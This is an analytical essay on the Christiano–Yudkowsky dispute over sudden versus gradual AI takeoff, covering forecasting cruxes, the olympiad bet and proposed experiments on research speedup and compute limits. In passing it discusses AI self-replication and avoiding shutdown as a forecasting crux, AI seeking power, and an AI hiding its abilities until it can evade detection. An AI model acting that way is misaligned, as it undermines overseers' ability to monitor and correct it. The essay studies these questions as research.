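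Yudkowsky then invented a test case in which DeepMind releases a superb translation program in 2023 that matches the previous best result with a twelfth of the training compute. Christiano wanted to know how good Google's own translation was by then, whether the new program was expensive to use, and whether the market was large compared with the cost of the research. He thought a real case would almost certainly be harder to evaluate. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would publish the necessary figures for an expensive model.

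Later research has made the unit harder to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with compute. If so, the same idea can fall below Christiano's fourfold threshold in a small experiment and far above it in a large one. The two men would have had to agree on the scale of the experiment as well as the threshold.

### What weak evidence does to a disagreement

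People who disagree can still learn from observations that favour one side only slightly, but they learn slowly. Suppose that one person gives a sudden jump a 20% chance and another gives it 80%. Five independent observations come in, and both people agree that each is 1.1 times as likely if a jump is coming. To update, they turn their probabilities into odds, the chance of a jump divided by the chance of no jump, and multiply:

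new odds = old odds × 1.1⁵ ≈ old odds × 1.61

The first person's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.40, which is a probability of 29%. The second person's rise from 4 to 6.4, or 87%. Both have responded correctly, but they are still 58 points apart instead of 60:

| Evidence | Person who began at 20% | Person who began at 80% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Five observations that both read as favouring a jump | 29% | 87% | 58 points |
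| Thirty-eight such observations | 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| Five observations that each reads as favouring their own side | 13% | 87% | 73 points |

The second person's odds start 16 times as high as the first person's and stay 16 times as high, because the evidence multiplies both by the same number. Their percentages come together only when there is enough evidence to push both close to 0 or both close to 100.

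These numbers are close to real ones. In the comments on the 2021 discussions, Christiano gave about a 30% chance that world output would double in one year without first doubling over four years, and perhaps 10–20% to the more extreme scenario Yudkowsky imagines. So he was not certain of a smooth takeoff. He could see several mildly surprising events, take each of them seriously, and still think Yudkowsky was probably mistaken.

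Codex is a real example of the last row of the table, where two people disagree about which view an observation supports. Yudkowsky and Christiano considered it in the same month, and each thought it fitted his own account. Yudkowsky said that it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level, since the best earlier assistant hadn't been useful. Christiano said that Codex wasn't useful yet either. He thought its first version had appeared somewhat before it could matter much, and that it would now improve steadily.

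Christiano and Yudkowsky started with very different beliefs about how technologies usually develop, so Robert Aumann's theorem on disagreement doesn't imply that either of them was being irrational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises the theorem, which proves that perfectly rational people can't knowingly disagree if they started with identical beliefs and know one another's current probabilities. The paper also notes that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice.

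### Beliefs that support one another

A crux is a belief that would change someone's view of the main question if it changed, and the cruxes in this dispute are connected. Someone who believes in a core of intelligence will probably choose human evolution as the natural comparison, because evolution is the only process known to have produced one. If LLMs don't have the core, their scores are weak evidence of what will happen when another system does. That leaves few relevant trends to extend, so reasoning from causes looks more attractive. Someone who thinks intelligence consists of many parts can instead choose past technology as the comparison, treat LLM trends as direct evidence, and trust them more than an untested theory.

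These links affect how much a person learns from each new result. Suppose smooth LLM progress is 90% likely if AGI will arrive gradually. Suppose also that, before a jump to AGI, smooth progress is 60% likely if AGI will be an LLM and 90% likely if it will be something else. A person who is 90% sure that AGI will be an LLM should then treat another smooth year as evidence of 1.43 to 1 against a jump. For a person who thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will be an LLM, the ratio is only 1.07 to 1. The people who most expect a jump often have the most reason to ignore LLM trends, so the evidence changes their minds least.

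In November 2021, Yudkowsky again used evolution to show how the beliefs fit together. He said a species needs a great deal of general intelligence before it beats specialised animals at their own tasks. Somebody who wanted to breed faster cheetahs 10,000 years ago would have envied falcons rather than humans. Likewise, investors could fund profitable robots and overlook the research that leads to AGI.

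Christiano replied that evolution had no equivalent of the event he cares about, which is AI starting to replace the people who design the robots. Even if AGI came from a separate line of research, he expected a mediocre version to be spectacularly valuable for speeding up research, years before the decisive one. He could sympathise with Yudkowsky's forecast only if he also accepted that this separate line would already be close to explosive self-improvement, so he had to change two beliefs at once. If someone gives each of two independent beliefs a 30% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 9%. An opponent who persuades them to raise one belief to 90% raises the combined chance only to 27%.

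Yudkowsky's position is similarly protected from some contrary evidence. He thought it possible, though less likely, that AGI would come from many small improvements in the research everyone was already funding. Even then, he said, he would expect strange, discontinuous and fatal results. So proving him wrong about secret ideas and neglected research would not have made him expect a smooth takeoff.

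Some combinations of views are coherent but rare. Someone could believe in a core and still expect gradual progress, perhaps because they think LLMs already have it, or reject the core and still expect a jump. Scott Alexander also holds an unusual mix, and expects new paradigms to continue the old trend. People like these would be useful in the debate because their opinions would show which cruxes matter by themselves.

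### An organised attempt to find cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a tournament in 2022 that revealed large disagreements between subject experts and general forecasters about threats to humanity. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people to investigate their disagreement about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the findings in March 2024 as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on research that might settle the matter.

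The eleven participants who were worried about AI were all subject experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

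| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap fell from 24.9 to 19.9 points, almost entirely because the worried group moved, and many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of understanding probably wasn't the main obstacle. Learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions would also be expected to help little, narrowing the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

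One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were not strong cruxes, though people often argue about them. The worried participants cared most about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power, so an answer that would persuade one group could easily leave the other unmoved.

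These forecasts were about catastrophe rather than continuity, and people can agree on one while disagreeing on the other. Cotra noted in 2021 that Carl Shulman thought an AI catastrophe more likely than Christiano did, although both doubted Yudkowsky's sudden jump. The study is still relevant to the dispute over continuity because the groups disagreed about some of the same background questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, but the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

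A reader suggested that this last difference might come from the subject rather than the people. Anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain what will cause it, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another reader answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that their failure to persuade people with good forecasting records should count against them. Both points also apply to the dispute over continuity. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't test whether the worried group trusted long arguments on other subjects, so their study can't show whether the group trusts such arguments in general or only on this topic.

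Later work hasn't filled the gap. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) presented the project in an academic journal. *Why They Disagree* (2025) examined what prominent optimists and pessimists had said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, and also concluded that people disagree mainly about causes, forecasts and what intelligence is, and less about morals. This supports the idea that background beliefs matter, but the study describes people's arguments and doesn't test what would change their minds. No comparable project seems to have brought together people who disagree specifically about continuity.

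Small changes of mind are also common when scholars in other fields work with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Participants rarely gave up their original theory, but they often came to understand the problem in more detail.

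### Social influences

There is some evidence that people's beliefs about AI depend on what their peers believe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could be conformity, but it could also be reasonable, because a well-informed colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something.

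Yudkowsky said that arguing with Robin Hanson for so long had made him much too conservative about how soon advanced AI would come and how early it would become general. If he was right, the debate distorted his forecast without bringing the two men into agreement.

The evidence about personality is much weaker. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences. Nobody measured either trait, and with 11 people in each group, even a real difference between the groups could easily be due to who happened to take part.

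## Observations that could change minds

An observation can help to settle this dispute if the two sides give it clearly different probabilities, if someone can measure it, and if it arrives while people can still act on the answer. The probabilities determine how strong the evidence is:

strength of evidence = probability if one side is right ÷ probability if the other side is right

Suppose one side gives an event a 90% chance and the other gives it 30%. If the event happens, that favours the first side by 3 to 1, and if it doesn't, that favours the second by 7 to 1 (70% ÷ 10%). If both sides give an event a 50% chance, the outcome favours neither, however dramatic the event is.

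### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky's one bet about AI concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, where school students get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. About 8% of them win gold. The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win gold under the same time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. In November 2021 Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano settled on 8%. Christiano published the terms early the next year in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They staked only their credit as forecasters:

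- Gold: 16% ÷ 8% = 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour
- No gold: 92% ÷ 84% ≈ 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour

Yudkowsky won in July 2025. An advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems within the time limit, scoring 35 out of 42 (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved the same five.

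Christiano wrote down beforehand how losing the bet would change his views. He would expect faster progress, raising his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He would also raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because losing would suggest that engineering effort matters more than slow, smooth growth in model size. But he thought the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had worked on proving theorems by machine. It also didn't test trend extrapolation, because there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

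AI systems now have a short record at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024, enough for silver, and 35 in 2025, enough for gold. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to get all 42. The top AI score therefore rose by seven points, the value of one problem, each year. The scores understate the progress, because DeepMind's 2024 systems needed two to three days and relied on experts to translate the problems into formal language. Still, the record looks more like fast, steady progress than a jump, so it mostly supports Yudkowsky on speed.

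Gold was also relatively easy to win at the 2025 contest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings from a coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one at 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems that easy. Two months earlier, another Google model had solved a problem rated 30, and DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI concludes that the new models were more reliable than earlier ones but showed no new kind of ability. Christiano had worried that the four contests covered by the bet gave an AI four chances of meeting an easy set of problems. He gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and none did so in 2025.

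People at OpenAI described the IMO result both as a surprise and as part of a trend. Willison (2025) quotes a statement that the result surprised even many of the company's own researchers. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces an announcement that places the IMO in a series of tests whose problems take the best people about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes. After the result, one reader of the bet's terms admitted to having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

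### What Christiano and Yudkowsky said would count

In the argument about EfficientZero, the Atari program, Christiano said that a big AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. EfficientZero itself didn't qualify. But if it had turned out to be crucial to getting robots to learn, he would have been "actually for real surprised", because much larger teams with over $100 million in funding were already working on that.

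The two sides expect different things here, and such an application could appear years before AGI. The weak point is measuring how crowded the field is and how big the application is, which Christiano said people should do quantitatively. He started by ranking fields from least to most crowded: learning Atari games from very little play, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected the field for anything close to transformative AI to be far more crowded than any of these, but he didn't say at what point a field stops being "uncrowded".

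Reasoning models show why the boundary between crowded and neglected fields matters. They quickly became a major application, and OpenAI, which released the first record-setting one, was among the best-funded companies in a crowded field. That fits Christiano's view. But developers had previously spent very little of their LLM compute on reinforcement learning, so someone on the other side could call it a neglected field. A usable version of the test would set the numbers beforehand, for example by requiring a product that earns $1 billion a year and whose main idea came from a field with fewer than 100 full-time researchers.

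Yudkowsky named three events he thought more likely under Christiano's view than under his own: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI, and the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the world ends. Christiano replied that he didn't expect many such programmers either, and that he expected the $10 trillion model only after people had already faced the danger of misaligned AI, which left only the economic doubling as a possible test between their views. He assumed he would think milder events, such as a $1 billion training run, much more likely than Yudkowsky would, but said that such events usually leave a worldview "modestly undermined" instead of falsified.

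They also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a risky prediction. They found no clean disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world. The lack of an earlier test is a serious weakness in his position as a scientific claim, but it doesn't make the position false, because a sudden change such as a landslide can be hard to foresee even the day before.

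### What would move Byrnes and Greenblatt

Byrnes has already adjusted his view slightly. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, recorded in early 2026, he said that he had never had a strong opinion about how far LLMs would get, but that he would probably have guessed they would be less capable than they had become. He also dropped his claim that LLMs would "plateau", because chess engines keep getting better at chess and so haven't plateaued either. He now says that LLMs will never match a human brain on some dimensions, and that they struggle more the further a task is from their training data.

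A claim that something will never happen is hard to test, but Byrnes made a more specific prediction in the comments on the interview. A reader imagined a million copies of a future Claude model each gathering a week of experience, which Anthropic would then use to train the next model. Byrnes doubted that this could produce open-ended new knowledge of the kind that generations of mathematicians have produced.

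Byrnes expects a model that keeps training on its own output to get worse in the long run. Mathematically, a model learns nothing from a very large, unfiltered sample of its output, because it is already the best possible predictor of that output. If developers sample only its more probable outputs, repeated training makes it ever more certain and less varied. To improve, the model would have to think about a question, reach a conclusion and train on the conclusion without the thinking that led to it. Byrnes grants that this might work a little, but he expects some conclusions to be wrong, training to lock them in, and those errors to cause more.

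Whether he is right depends on how many new errors each old one causes. If 100 false conclusions lead to 80 in the next round, and the ratio stays the same, about 11 are left after ten rounds. If they lead to 120, there are about 620 after ten rounds. Another reader thought agents could keep the number of new errors down by running experiments and consulting people before they trained on anything.

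This is one of the best tests available because Byrnes and the people who expect LLMs to become AGI predict opposite results, and a developer could measure the outcome on fresh problems after each round. Byrnes expects an answer "soon enough". The main difficulty is choosing the subject. Byrnes points out that people invented mathematics without proof assistants, so success in mathematics with Lean checking every proof wouldn't impress him much. A fair test needs a field where the model must judge most of its own conclusions, and both sides should agree on the field before seeing any results.

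Greenblatt's views have moved a little in the other direction. He wrote in 2025 that the sudden-takeoff view makes almost no prediction about investment in earlier AI, while a slower takeoff implies that investment should become massive. Investment did become massive, which he treats as evidence of about 2 to 1 for a slower takeoff. That roughly cancels the olympiad result, since Christiano said that losing the bet would take him from 30% to 50% on a hard takeoff, and evidence of 2 to 1 the other way would bring him back to 33%.

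Greenblatt would also worry if LLMs began to improve more with each increase in effective compute, which combines hardware with better algorithms. He estimates that they currently gain about one human standard deviation in performance per tenfold increase, and he can easily imagine this rising to between four and six at the point of AGI. In his Go comparison, strongly superhuman play was 5.5 standard deviations above skilled play. A gain of that size would take 24 times as much effective compute at four standard deviations per tenfold increase, and only 8 times as much at six. A rising rate would be an early warning of a fast takeoff, and developers could look for it now by comparing models of different sizes with people on the same tasks. They would need a better scale than the benchmarks provide, because models' abilities are so uneven by human standards.

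One reader would take it as strong evidence that AGI requires a new paradigm if LLMs haven't fully automated AI research by 2030 to 2032, because by then growth in compute will have to slow and easily available training text will be running out. But Greenblatt says his expectation of a slower takeoff doesn't depend much on LLMs. He also relies on the general pattern that people get a bad version of a technology before a good one. If LLMs miss the deadline, he could change his mind about them without much changing his view on sudden jumps in AI progress.

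### Signs to watch for

Byrnes's forecast implies that a small group could one day match the best models with very little compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) discusses a mild example, DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But DeepSeek is a leading company, and at Ho's best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain each year, an elevenfold reduction is only about one year of progress. A 1,000-fold reduction would equal three years of such gains and be much harder to explain as ordinary progress. The group would also have to train its model without distillation, which relies on compute that someone else used to train another model.

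People who expect continuous progress should find such an event very surprising, and it would be fairly easy to measure if the group disclosed its methods. But it might come too late, because Byrnes expects a short takeoff. Its absence isn't very informative yet, because in 2025 he thought the new paradigm was probably at least five years away.

If AI made research twice as fast well before it made it ten times as fast, that would support Christiano. In his crossover argument, if AI's contribution doubles every year, research reaches twice the human pace about three years before it reaches ten times that pace. Yudkowsky thought that AIs which were "less complete, less self-contained" than a civilisation would be much less useful, so he had less reason to expect a long intermediate stage. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that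 this stage has begun. Its length will be more informative than its start, and could become clear in the next year. The AI Futures Project's figures imply a speedup of between threefold and almost tenfold by November 2027. Byrnes could accept any of these results, because he expects the jump to come from something else.

A sustained break from the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index is easier to observe but less useful. If the index rose by 28 points a year instead of 14, Christiano could attribute the change to AI speeding up research, as he expects, and Yudkowsky could say that popular benchmarks measure the wrong things. A single release that beat the previous record by 28 points would better distinguish their views, because it would equal two years of progress at the usual rate. Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance of a jump that size before AI can fully automate AI research. It would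 mean a score of about 202, up from the record of 174 that Claude Fable 5.2 set in November 2026. The developer would need to disclose its training compute so that others could rule out increased spending as the cause.

Christiano's output test, whether the world economy doubles over four years before it doubles in one, clearly separates his view from Yudkowsky's and uses figures that governments already collect. But the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and even if growth reached the necessary 19% a year that January, the doubling wouldn't be complete until the end of 2030. In discussing a bet on growth, Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky could collect if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He called this unsatisfying because the payment would come right before the end. A single year of 10% growth would be an earlier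 sign in Christiano's favour, though a weaker one.

| Observation | Continuity side expects | Discontinuity side expects | Late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | 8% chance (Christiano) | At least 16% (Yudkowsky) | Happened in July 2025 | Mostly about speed |
| Big application from an insight in an uncrowded field | Very rarely | Now and then | No agreed case | No definition of "uncrowded" |
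| LLMs keep improving by learning from their own conclusions | Yes, if LLMs lead to AGI | No (Byrnes) | Unsettled | Needs a field without automatic checking |
| Small group matches the best models with a thousandth of the compute | Almost never | Yes, with a new paradigm (Byrnes) | DeepSeek-V3 needed about a tenth of a rival's chip-hours | May come too late |
| Research goes twice as fast well before ten times as fast | Yes | Not necessarily | About twice as fast at Anthropic | Uninformative about a new paradigm |
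| One release gains two years on the Epoch index | Unlikely | More likely, though the index may miss it | Latest record about five months early | Spending could also cause it |
| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | About 70% chance (Christiano) | No (Yudkowsky) | Growth far below 19% a year | May come too late |

### Experiments with compute held fixed

Researchers could gather new evidence now by running experiments. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that theory and statistics on existing data have yielded most of what they can about whether AI could rapidly improve its own software. When they used the number of published papers to measure research effort, their central estimates of r were above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress, but the ranges also included values below 1. Paper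 counts also miss ideas from other fields. The transformer uses a kind of connection between layers that came largely from research on images.

They then tried figures for OpenAI. On a logarithmic scale, they put yearly growth at 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. Let ε be the percentage by which research output rises when compute for experiments rises by 1%. If compute stays fixed while AI supplies the labour, the effective value of r is:

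r = (1 − ε) × 1.1 ÷ (1.3ε + 0.85(1 − ε))

Ho and Whitfill use ε = 0.67, which gives r = 0.32, so progress would slow down. With the same growth figures, r exceeds 1 only if ε is below about 0.16. But they didn't get 0.67 from an experiment. They inferred it from how companies divide their spending between compute and staff, assuming competitive markets. The formula also leaves out the possibility that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs.

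One proposal is to give researchers compute budgets at random and see how much each group discovers. If ε is 0.67, a group with ten times the compute should make 4.7 times as much progress. If ε is 0.16, it should make only about 1.4 times as much. Individual groups would vary a lot, but a difference that large should be detectable without an enormous number of groups. Past data can't easily replace such an experiment, since Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from past data.

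AI agents make a second version possible. A company could not hire 100 times as many researchers for a month, but it could run 100 times as many agents on the same research problem while limiting their experiments to the same chips. Under the formula with equal weights for labour and compute, progress would be ten times as fast if ρ is 0 and only twice as fast if it is −1.

Poor coordination might also slow the agents down. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that, even with millions of virtual researchers, how well people or AIs can divide research, coordinate it and combine the results could limit progress. To distinguish this limit from a shortage of compute, the company could compare 100 agents working for a day with one agent working for 100 days.

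Some historical evidence suggests that fixed hardware slows progress. Davidson compares two estimates of how quickly efficiency improved in image recognition. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI didn't hold the level fixed and estimated a doubling time of 9 months. The faster estimate may reflect easy ideas that became available with each increase in hardware. The two methods differ in other ways, so a controlled experiment would still be valuable.

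These experiments would show whether a software takeoff can sustain itself. They would help researchers choose between models of continuous progress that predict different speeds, but reveal little about whether one idea could cause a jump.

### From small models to large ones

The likelihood of sudden jumps depends more directly on whether gains found in small models carry over to large ones. If the most important ideas work only at large scale, a small group is unlikely to find one before the big companies do. Josephson and colleagues tested several improvements on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three that also help small models gave a combined 3.5-fold gain. Published estimates of the gains from the transformer and some of its derivatives are 10- to 50-fold or more at large scale, and Josephson concludes that the largest advances have needed a lot of compute to develop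 and test.

The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, brought little benefit when its inventors tried it on small models in 2019 but later became important in large ones, so a small laboratory could easily have missed it. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the modern transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at a small scale, so somebody with little compute could have noticed its advantage. Josephson tested only one size of model and relied on the literature to classify many of the ideas, while Gundlach's largest transformer was even smaller than Josephson's models.

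Researchers could run a stronger test by trying a batch of new ideas on small models and recording predictions about which will help most at 1,000 times the compute. They would then train the large models, including some with ideas that had looked useless. If the small tests predict the results well, major discoveries are within reach of many groups, as Byrnes expects, and automated research needs less compute. If they predict badly, a large company could find an important idea that nobody else would have noticed, which might still produce a jump, but not one from a small group.

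Ho and Whitfill concede that only a few organisations can afford tests at the largest scale. One reader doubted that their proposal would add much to existing machine learning research. The reader may be partly right about this experiment, since companies routinely test ideas on small models before using them in large ones. These companies probably have years of relevant results, including failures, and could publish a summary without revealing the ideas.

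The proposal also recommends controlled experiments on how much software progress comes from data. Patel and Han have since run a small one, comparing old and new model designs and datasets. If most progress requires new data, AI has less to gain from thinking alone. Such experiments test whether progress, at least in LLMs, comes from a few ideas or many.

### Measuring the speedup inside laboratories

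METR's assessment of Anthropic relied heavily on confidential evidence, so outsiders need measures they can check. In July 2026 Epoch AI published one based on contributions to the code of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The share of working days on which Codex collaborators added a very large piece of work rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This suggests that AI is helping, but a company can write four times as much code without making four times as much progress in research.

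A randomised trial would measure the causal effect better. A laboratory could choose 5% of its research tasks at random and forbid staff to use AI on them. If AI makes people twice as fast, the forbidden tasks take twice as long, and total working time rises by only about 5%. The information seems important enough to justify the extra time. The trial would show how much AI helps with individual tasks, while an index of capabilities would show whether faster work leads to better models. If the laboratory repeated both measurements every three months, it could see how quickly a twofold speedup grows and whether the causal models predict that growth better than extrapolation does.

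### Beyond the reach of these tests

None of these experiments can show whether a partial core of intelligence would be useless, because nobody knows how to build the parts. Training LLMs on their own conclusions could reveal that they lack something people have, but not whether the missing piece would arrive in a weak form or how quickly it would improve. A reader of Ho and Whitfill suggested directly studying the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as how much data a system needs and whether it can keep learning as it works. Progress on these obstacles could show whether memory and learning improve gradually, as Greenblatt expects, but only for methods people have already tried.

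Observations also can't settle the comparison with human evolution. Biologists may learn more about when language appeared or how brains changed, and that could strengthen or weaken particular explanations of the human leap. But they can't rerun evolution to find out how often a species like ours would appear, and no test of current AI can establish how much weight to give that one case against the history of ships and aeroplanes.

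Yudkowsky imagined an AI that does nothing suspicious until it is good enough to avoid being caught. Developers can test whether current models hide what they can do. Finding clumsy attempts would support the expectation that warnings come first, but finding none could mean either that the models aren't hiding anything or that they are already hiding it well.
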